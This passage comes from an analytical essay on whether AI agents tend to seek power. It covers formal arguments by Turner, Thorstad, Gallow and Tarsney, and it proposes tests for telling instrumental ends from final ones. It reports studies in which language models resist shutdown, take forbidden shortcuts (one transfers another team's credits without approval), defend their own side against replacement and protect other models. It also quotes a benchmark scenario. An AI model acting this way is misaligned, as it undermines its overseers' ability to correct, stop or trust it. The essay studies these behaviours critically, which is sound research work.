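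Patience matters because B and C are further away than A. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0.95 and 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. If A has the 0.95, the robot goes there, because the reward of 1 is one turn further away and is discounted to 0.9. The robot therefore chooses A in four of the six possible arrangements. This is why their theorem about where agents end up applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an endless run, which makes delays irrelevant.

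The same counting suggests that patient agents will tend to avoid being switched off. If the hall also had a switch that turned the robot off for good, being off would be one of four final states, and only one of four equally likely ends would lead the robot there. In the game Pac-Man, a player about to meet a ghost on the left can reach thousands of other outcomes by going right. Most reward functions therefore favour going right, though most are nothing like the game's own score.

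But the count, like POWER, depends on how finely the observer divides the outcomes. If each of the three shelves in room A is treated as a separate outcome, the robot goes to A under three of five equally likely ends.

Thorstad uses the same weakness against the argument about shutdown. He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep. Once there, it can never return. With a hundred such states beside the robot's three rooms, 100 of 103 ends would send it to Dreamland. If the count predicts what agents will do, adding dream states would be an easy way to retire dangerous ones. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all the dream states as much the same. That reply seems right, but it no longer relies on the count, because an observer has to know which differences agents are likely to care about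 before counting anything.

Most ends can also favour the option with less power. Suppose someone bricks up the door from the hall to A and builds a landing next to the hall. From the landing, the robot can go to A or to the workshop. A patient robot can reach all three rooms from the landing, so its POWER there is 3/4, compared with 2/3 in the workshop. But a robot that wants B or C would go straight to the workshop, since the landing would be a detour. Turner and colleagues prove that this can happen, using an example with the same scores.

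"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" counts an action as power-seeking if it leads to states with more POWER, whatever the agent's reason for taking it. A robot may go to the workshop only because it has to pass through it to reach B, and may care no more about having options than a robot that goes to A. The theorem helps predict where agents go, but it doesn't show that they want power.

### Agents that make mistakes and agents that learn

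Real agents seldom find the best policy, but in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli show that agents can tend to seek power without it. The tendency depends on whether changing a setting, such as the agent's end, would redirect its behaviour. Suppose the robot is clumsy and leaves the hall by the right door only four times in five. Averaged over the three ends, its chance of going to the workshop is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6. That is lower than the 2/3 for a perfect robot, but still more than half. A robot that went to A regardless of its end would have no such tendency.

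Turner and Tadepalli suggest that training may work in a similar way, because rewarding a system for different things would give it different internal goals. They call this speculation, and Thorstad replies that it goes well beyond what they have proved.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár study trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Suppose trainers reward the robot for reaching B in a building that has no off switch. Many ends are consistent with this training, because it never involved being switched off. Krakovna and Kramár assume that an agent has learned one of the ends that fit its training, and prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that it will probably avoid shutdown when it first has the choice. This improves on counting every conceivable end, because it uses evidence about how the agent acquired its end. But Thorstad points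 out that the result is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which isn't the same as trying to gain power over people.

### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Bostrom argues that because certain things would help with most ends, many agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow denies that this follows. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad similarly says that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Most agents we know well have several ends, and pursuing power can set back any of them.

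An agent that weighs up the possible results has reason to seek power only if

p × V(success) + (1 − p) × V(failure) − c > V(best alternative)

where p is the chance of success, c is the cost of trying, and each V is how well the agent can expect to do in that case.

Suppose the robot is about to enter the chute that would drop it into one of the three rooms at random. It could instead go back to the hall and choose a room, but only by crossing a weak floor that might give way and leave it stuck forever. If it wants only B, the chute gives it a 1/3 chance, so it should cross if the floor is less than 2/3 likely to collapse. If B and C would suit it equally well, it should accept a risk of up to 1/3. If it values A at 1 and the others at 0.9, the limit is about 7%, and if it likes all three rooms equally, it shouldn't cross. The hall gives every one of these robots more power than the chute,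 but they should accept very different risks to reach it.

Gallow argues that we can't assume seeking power would have almost no drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. A drawback is just something the agent doesn't want, so if we know nothing about its desires, we don't know whether it would mind the time, the conflict or the damage to other things.

An agent may seek some power without seeking a great deal of it. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) argues in six steps that misaligned AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Thorstad argues that this argument requires agents to seek so much power that their success would be catastrophic. Many people want a salary, but very few try to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail.

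He also objects that the theorems treat agents as clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to consider the reasons against doing so. One reply, from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, is that a mind could understand those reasons without caring about them. Thorstad accepts that someone could argue this about future AI systems, but says the theorems assume it without argument.

In another of his examples, someone can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these actions would make helping her the wrong choice, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. This is a good objection to applying the counting argument to an agent whose ends are partly known, but it is less effective when the ends are unknown. Tarsney says that if we can't be sure our training has worked, even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent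 will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. So counting ends can provide a first guess, but an observer should drop it quickly once there is evidence about the particular agent.

### What survives when desires are random

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires might be random, and imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. We have no reason to expect her to like any outcome more than another, and we can't infer how much she likes one outcome from how much she likes another. If she makes a single choice between two actions, even between gathering resources and dancing the Macarena, she is equally likely to prefer either.

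Some biases appear when there are more options or more stages. With three or more actions, Sia is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. An action with only one possible result is as attractive as that result, which may be very attractive. An action with many possible results is valued at an average of their values, which is less likely to be extreme. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances of Sia choosing each of the three actions are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He sees no reason to think that this bias favours power. Increasing one's own intelligence, for instance, may leave a lot to chance, because it is hard to predict what one will do afterwards.

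Sia is also biased towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose she can take one prize today or wait and choose one of nine others tomorrow. She has only a one-in-ten chance of liking today's prize best, so she will probably wait. The robot goes from the hall to the workshop more often than to A for the same reason, so Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues on this point.

But an agent can be biased towards having later choices without being biased towards staying alive. In another of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing can lead to many more choices than stopping, so if her desires are random, she will probably play. Gallow's assumptions treat death as just another outcome, which she may like or dislike. Playing seems absurd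 to us because we imagine her wanting something she has to be alive to do. The prediction therefore depends on what "random" means here. Someone who expects an AI to want things that take time and effort to achieve has already assumed something about its desires, and would reasonably predict that it will choose the safe option.

Tarsney defends part of the convergence thesis on weaker assumptions. His random agent is no more likely to value one outcome than another, could have any pattern of values, and isn't indifferent to everything. He proves that this agent is more likely than not to choose a position that gives more power by inclusion (one with all the options of the alternative and some extra), and virtually certain to choose one that gives more power by interiority. If the robot wants exactly one of the three rooms, ignores delay, and tosses a coin when indifferent, it will choose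 the hall over the workshop two times out of three.

Gallow thinks such results come too easily. Having a power is never a drawback if an agent can get it without giving anything up, but the same is true of having birthday candles, and nobody predicts that robots will collect candles. Tarsney answers that the results also show which agents would take a risk to gain power, as the robot does on the weak floor. The results also cover some of the more specific goals on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, which has roughly the same result as being destroyed, and an agent that gets information without giving anything up can ignore it.

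Even so, Tarsney concludes that convergence may predict little about agents whose ends are unknown, because so few real choices can be ranked in these ways. The main exception is an agent with a good chance of nearly absolute power, which most agents would find tempting unless they already expected to do very well or would have to sacrifice a great deal for it. The prediction is far weaker in a world of many strong agents, where even the strongest can't hope for so much power and trying to get it is dangerous. But by Hobbes's argument, rivals also give an agent a reason to want more power, even as they make it riskier to pursue.

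### Whether a mind will protect its ends

Omohundro and Bostrom both expect agents to resist changes to their final ends. Suppose the robot's end is B, and a button in the hall would change that end to A. If the robot presses the button, it will go to A and never reach B, so it seems to have a good reason not to press it.

Gallow also finds that an agent with random desires will often choose to keep them. In a simple case, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or take on new desires that will make her choose a. The three possible results are a with her old desires, b with her old desires, and a with the new ones. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires two times out of three. In another case, Sia wants only to press the left-hand button as often as possible, but pressing it makes her want only to press the right-hand one, which changes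 her back again. Here she should press the left-hand button even though it changes her desires.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) rejects the idea that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. It argues that rationality about means only requires an agent to take the steps needed for the ends it has. An agent doesn't violate this requirement by giving up an end, because it no longer has that end. Whether it should have kept the end depends on which ends there is reason to have, but the case for convergence relies only on rationality about means.

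This is persuasive when an end lapses, as when someone loses interest in chess. It is less persuasive about the robot's button, because the robot would press it while B was still its end. A robot that plans from a map could foresee that pressing the button would stop it from reaching B. To predict whether a mind will protect its ends, an observer should therefore find out whether a change to them would result from an action the mind considers in advance. For example, an AI system might have no tendency to keep its goals from drifting, but still object when it learns that its developers are about to retrain it.

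### Power as something an end requires

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) offers another way to think about the first premise. Aristotle held that some things are necessary only if a particular end is to be achieved. Building a house requires materials such as bricks and beams, though having them doesn't make a house inevitable. In the same way, the robot needs a gripper if it is to reach B. Fourie regards AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from the people who design, train and use them. When such an end takes a long time to achieve in a world with limited resources, getting resources may become necessary even if nobody asked for it.

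Similar behaviour can also arise by accident. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. An AI system's training, its users' requests and the setting where it runs may likewise combine in ways no one planned. Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as a normal feature of complex artefacts, rather than expect to remove them like bugs.

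The idea of necessity explains the robot's gripper well, but it doesn't show that most ends require much power. If the robot's end is A, it doesn't need the gripper, and if its end is B, an engineer could remove that need by leaving the door open. One of Fourie's suggestions is to limit how far ahead a system plans. A robot that considered only its next move would see no benefit in going to the workshop, but it would also never get to B. Shorter planning therefore works best for jobs that don't need long plans.

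### A checklist for a modest end and an ambitious one

In *When Should We Worry About AI Power-Seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith groups the conditions for power-seeking under agency, motivation and incentives. The agent must be able to make and carry out plans, and its planning must guide what it does. It must care about results in the world, over a long enough period for power to be useful. Seeking power must also be its best option overall, given its chance of success, how well it could do without seeking power, and any objection it has to the methods involved.

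The table applies these conditions to one capable machine with two different ends, both of which appear in Gallow's examples.

| Condition | Fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible | Calculate as many digits of pi as possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency:** can it plan, and does planning guide what it does? | Yes, though a fixed routine might be enough | Yes, if it chooses how to get the digits and doesn't just run a program |
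| **Motivation:** does it care about results in the world? | Yes, about having the milk delivered | Yes, if it wants the digits to exist and not just to do the next sum well |
| **Motivation:** over how long? | Less than an hour | As long as it can keep going |
| **Incentives:** how well can it do without more power? | Almost perfectly | Far less well than it could with more computers |
| **Incentives:** what would trying cost? | Delay, which defeats the purpose | Some lost computing time, and perhaps being switched off |
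| **Incentives:** does it object to the methods? | Unknown, but it hardly matters | Unknown, and it could decide the matter |

Suppose a machine trying to get milk has a 99% chance of success with an ordinary trip to the shop. Even if controlling the shop would guarantee the milk, an attempt to take control would need more than a 99% chance of working to improve the machine's odds, and it would take longer. The machine might still bring some cash in case its card fails, which slightly increases its power and takes almost no effort.

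Now suppose the same machine could calculate a trillion digits of pi on its own computer, or 100 trillion if it seized other computers with a hundred times as much computing power. If it values every digit equally, it should try to seize them whenever its chance of success is above 1%, even if failing would leave it with no digits. If it only wanted a trillion digits, it would have no reason to take the risk. And if it had a strong enough objection to stealing, it would leave the other computers alone however many digits it wanted.

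A small change in the wording of the modest end can give the machine a reason to seek more power. If the end is instead to make the milk's arrival as certain as possible, with no deadline, some tiny risk will always remain, and more power might help to remove it.

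## How to tell whether something is sought as an end or for its use

In Benson-Tilsen's example, a farmer turns the soil, sows seed, pulls up weeds, sprays for pests and fences out animals. Each job makes an onlooker more certain that the farmer is trying to grow crops. But none of them shows what the crops are for, because the farmer would do much the same work whether they meant to eat the crops or sell them. Similarly, an observer who sees an agent gather money, allies or computing power can't tell from this alone whether the agent wants them for their own sake, for some further end, or not at all.

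The last possibility is the easiest to check. An author may accumulate money only because royalties go into an account they never look at. If the payments stop by mistake and the author finds out but does nothing, they probably weren't seeking money.

Benson-Tilsen gives two main reasons why widely useful goals hide the ends behind them. One is that useful resources are often interchangeable. Someone who earns dollars can change them into euros or gold and spend any of these on almost anything, so an observer learns little from the kind of money they gather. The observer learns more when converting money is inconvenient. A traveller who picks up a few hundred dollars' worth of local currency on arrival probably plans some small purchases nearby. But people also work to make resources more interchangeable, because that makes them more useful. A medieval farmer couldn't heat the house with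 an ox or grind wheat with sunlight. Electricity can now heat houses and grind wheat, so it is harder to guess why a company buys electricity than it was to guess why someone had bought an ox.

The other reason is that many ends share the same intermediate end, as the convergence argument predicts. For instance, when the robot goes to the workshop, an observer can rule out room A as its end but can't tell from the trip whether its end is B or C.

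Popular intermediate ends are also the ones an observer is most likely to see. Benson-Tilsen compares this to catching a bus. If buses arrive at random, only about 37% of them follow a longer gap than average, but those buses pick up about 74% of the passengers, so most passengers ride a crowded bus. Similarly, most of what an observer sees an agent do may be what many other agents would do too. Benson-Tilsen suspects that an agent could get most of the way to a very unusual end by doing these common things, since so much of the work is preparation.

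An observer can learn something from what an agent gives up. A farmer who plants crops knowing that a hated government will seize the harvest can't be very determined to keep food from that government. To learn more, the observer usually has to change something and see how the agent responds.

### Taking away the use

Suppose a government announces that its banknotes will be worthless in a month. People who save the notes to buy things later will spend or exchange them, while a collector may keep a few.

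We can make the test more exact with the robot. Suppose the machine in the workshop now waits for the robot to ask for a gripper, and fitting it takes a turn. An engineer replaces the workshop's two doors with ones that open at a push, and updates the robot's map. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that wants only B gets 0.9 by leaving the workshop at once and 0.81 by stopping for the gripper, so it should leave without it. If it stops anyway, it may want the gripper for itself. But the test can miss a weak liking. If getting the gripper gives a single reward of g, stopping is worth 0.9g + 0.81, which is more than 0.9 only if g is above 0.1.

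*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind. The language model GPT-OSS-20B had to find its way across a grid described to it in text. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key in every run. Without the door, the key was useless, and the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. It was still somewhat drawn to the key, since 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. In another version, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, and the model picked it up about 67% of the time.

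Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in video games. This association seems too weak to call an end, because the model usually ignored the key when fetching it meant a detour. But an observer who had seen only the version with two paths might easily have concluded that the model sought keys as an end.

A test of whether something is sought for its use should remove the usefulness and change nothing else. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one version of each job, the rules allowed the shortcut and it helped, and the models took it in about 8% of runs. In another version, the rules still allowed the shortcut but it no longer helped, and the rate fell to about 0.5%. Since the shortcut was allowed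 in both versions, a rule against it can't explain the drop.

Continued pursuit doesn't prove that the thing is an end. The agent may not know that the thing has become useless, like a villager who keeps saving old banknotes because he hasn't heard that they are no longer valid. Or the agent may have another use for it, like someone who can no longer buy a house but is still saving for a boat.

### Changing the worth of the outcome

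Psychologists who study animals often change how much an animal wants an outcome, while leaving the link between the action and the outcome unchanged. A classic example is Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind for free. They then made some rats ill after they ate the earned pellets, and others ill after they ate the free ones, so that each group came to avoid one kind. When the rats were allowed to press the lever again, now without getting any food, those that avoided the earned pellets pressed less than the others.

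The lever delivered nothing during the test, so the rats couldn't learn then that pressing it brought a food they disliked. They had to combine two things they already knew, that pressing led to that food and that they no longer wanted it. Illness alone doesn't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. So the rats had been pressing the lever at least partly to get the food.

Long training can remove this effect. In experiments that Adams published in 1982, making the food unpleasant reduced pressing by rats that had earned 100 pellets, but not by rats that had earned 500, even though they too had learned to avoid the food. The usual explanation is that pressing had become a habit, triggered by the sight of the lever regardless of what the result is worth, so their persistence doesn't show that pressing had become a final end. The evidence that this happens in people is weaker.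 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in 2018 in which longer training did not produce the same change.

Someone who works overtime to save for a house might then inherit one. If they keep working overtime in the same office, they may want money for itself, have another use for it, or be used to staying late. An observer can check for habit by changing what they must do to earn the money, for example by moving the paid overtime to a different office. Someone who wants the money will move to the new office, while someone with a habit is more likely to stay at the old desk.

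### Offering a cheaper route

An agent that wants something only as a step should drop it when a better way to its end appears. Suppose an engineer opens a door from the hall straight into room B. For a robot that wants B, the new route is worth 0.9 and the route through the workshop 0.81, so it should use the new door. If it knows about the door and still goes to the workshop, it must want something else, such as room C or the gripper. Opening a second door from the hall to C would distinguish these two. Adding routes can therefore identify the further end, whereas making the gripper useless shows only that there is one.

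The opposite change is to block a route. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave models jobs in which, in the main version, the rules forbade the shortcut. Models took it in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure could finish the job, and in 37 of 210 when the procedure couldn't. Telling them that the job was critical made no difference. These results suggest that when the models took the shortcut, they usually wanted to finish the job, and that they weren't looking for an excuse to take it.

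The amount an agent takes is another clue. In one of the jobs, a cloud service was about to run out of credits, and the forbidden shortcut was to take some from another team without approval. When the official route was blocked, a model called GLM-5.1 transferred exactly the 500 credits it was short. An agent that sought credits for their own sake would have had a reason to take more. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

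These averages hide large differences between models. Two versions of Google's Gemini took 57 of the 86 shortcuts in the study's 1,680 runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none.

An agent may also refuse an easier way to get something for an unrelated reason. Someone who turns down a free car from a stranger and keeps saving for one probably does so because they distrust the stranger, not because they love saving.

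### Many explanations for the same conduct

All these tests assume that the agent is reasonably good at pursuing its ends. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann show how much depends on this in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They treat an agent's conduct as the product of two things that the observer can't see:

π = p(R)

Here R is the reward, which expresses the agent's ends; p is the planner, which turns any reward into a policy; and π is the resulting policy. The observer sees only π, and many pairs of p and R produce the same π.

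Suppose the robot goes to the workshop and then to B. A perfect planner whose end is to be in B would do this. So would a planner that always does the worst possible thing for its ends, if its end is to stay out of B. A machine that follows a fixed list of these moves would do it whatever its end was.

An experiment can distinguish the machine with the list from a robot that wants B, but it can't distinguish the perfectly bad planner, which is as bad as possible at avoiding B. If the engineer opens a door from the hall to B, the planner will go straight through it, just as a robot that wants B would. The two would behave alike in every building anyone could construct.

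Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behavior isn't enough to identify their ends, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the simplest one that fits. For example, only two minus signs turn a good planner with one end into a perfectly bad planner with the opposite end. They expect the true account of a person to be more complicated than the absurd ones because it has to include all the particular mistakes people make.

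So an observer has to assume something that conduct alone can't establish, such as that people who eat when they are hungry aren't trying to starve. We make such assumptions about each other all the time. They are mostly safe because we know a good deal about how people plan and where they go wrong, but they are less safe for an unfamiliar machine.

It may help to examine a model's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct, from GPT-OSS-20B's activity, the model's map of its own position, the walls and the goal. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this decoded map. This suggests that the model often went wrong because its map of the layout was wrong, not because it had stopped pursuing the goal. But the decoded maps were imprecise, and overall the model's moves fitted them slightly less well than they fitted the real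 grid. Changing the activity in a single layer also failed to change the model's choices, so it isn't clear that the model was acting on the decoded map.

### Why AI models seem to protect themselves

Language models sometimes argue against being shut down, or act to prevent it. A model might do this because it wants to keep running for its own sake, or because it wants to finish a task that it can't finish once it is off. It might also have misread its instructions, or be imitating a character, such as the threatened computer in a science fiction story. These explanations lead to different predictions:

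| Explanation | Shutdown comes only after the task | Instructions clearly put shutdown first | The model gets the opposite role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running is an end | It still resists | It resists, unless it cares more about obeying | It still favours its own program |
| Running is a useful step | It complies | It complies if obeying matters more than the task | It does whatever the new task requires |
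| It misread an instruction | It complies if the conflict has gone | It complies | No particular change |
| It is imitating a role | It does what the character would do | It complies if the character would | It defends the new role |

In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues designed InstrumentalEval to measure this and similar behaviour. Its 76 written scenarios cover shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. A second model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour being tested.

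In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the test on one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. After the model learned to copy example answers, 25% of its responses showed the behaviour. The rate rose to 38% after a stage that trained it to prefer some answers to others, and to 46% early in a final stage that rewarded correct answers to problems such as maths questions. By the end of that stage, the rate had fallen to 12%, so more training with these rewards didn't steadily increase the behaviour in this model. The rates are uncertain because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues note that the model may have stopped reasoning this way, or only stopped expressing it.

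A high score doesn't show that a model seeks survival or power as an end. One scenario puts the model in charge of a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and asks for its plans, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that proposes a hidden step may simply be answering the question.

The scores also depend heavily on instructions. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added a short passage to the end of every scenario. Qwen3-30B Instruct showed instrumentally convergent behaviour in 82% of its answers when it was encouraged to finish its task without interruption, and in 3% when it was instructed to be open and accept human overrides. The test therefore gives little reason to think the model sought survival as an end, though survival could still have been a weak end that gave way to instructions.

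In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind followed up on other researchers' finding that some models interfered with a shutdown that would have stopped them from finishing a set of maths problems. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a similar task and counted anything except immediate compliance as resistance. The model complied in 84% of runs when instructed to allow the shutdown, and in all 1,000 runs when also instructed that this took priority over everything else. It still always complied when it was told that the machine would be wiped and the model replaced.

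They also went back to the original instructions and moved the shutdown to after the task, and again the model always complied. This is the most informative result, because staying on was no longer useful for the task. If staying on were an end for the model, it would have had as much reason to resist shutdown after the task as before, but if it were only a means to finishing the maths, that reason would have gone. One reason for caution is that the model often questioned in its written reasoning whether the situation was a trick.

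The researchers who ran the original experiment agree that the models were trying to finish the task, not to survive, although they found that similar wording didn't stop the resistance in every model. People disagree more about whether the models had misread anything. One critic argued that a model might see that staying on is useful and comply only because it cares more about an explicit order. Nanda replied that it matters whether a model gets a goal from its instructions or carries one from situation to situation, since developers can change the instructions. The critic's explanation fits the results about as well as a misreading does, because both would make the model comply once the order was clear.

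Models can also misjudge instructions in ordinary use. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had read more into routine instructions than anyone intended.

Whether a model favours replacing a system seems to depend a great deal on the role it is playing. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether to replace a software system with a slightly better one. Each model answered twice with the same figures, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. They counted how often each model favoured its own side in both roles. Most models did so in more than 40% of cases, and the rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok.

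Both systems were fictional, so neither answer would have kept the model's own program running. The models defended whichever system the prompt told them they were, which fits imitating a role at least as well as wanting to survive. When the prompt told Qwen3-30B Instruct to accept replacement, its rate fell from 77% to 32%. Migliarini and colleagues take the remaining 32% as a sign of a robust objective that competes with instructions, but it could also mean that the model doesn't follow instructions very reliably.

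A low rate is ambiguous too. When the researchers used real models' names and test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to give way to almost any rival, including some with worse results. It may therefore have scored well by deferring to others rather than by weighing the figures.

When a model protects something other than itself, finishing its task is a less convincing explanation. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model its researchers tested acted to protect another model, though nobody had given it that goal. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that models may have learned the pattern from human data, in which people protect those they care about, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Such an aversion would be closer to an end of the model's own than imitating people would be.

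*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examines two prominent studies of self-preservation and finds that role-playing and following instructions could still explain the results. Both studies confronted models with a sudden, obvious threat. Neither tested for quieter behaviour, such as gathering resources long before any threat appeared, which would be harder to explain as a reaction to a dramatic scene.

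Researchers can also train a motive into a model, so that they know more about its cause. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving. When shutdown came up, these models argued against it by citing unfinished work and what they had learned about their users. A model that wanted to keep running only for the sake of its work would give the same reasons, so the reasons alone don't show whether a model seeks continued operation as an end. A more informative test would be to pass the work and the knowledge to a successor, make sure the model knows this, and see whether it still objects.
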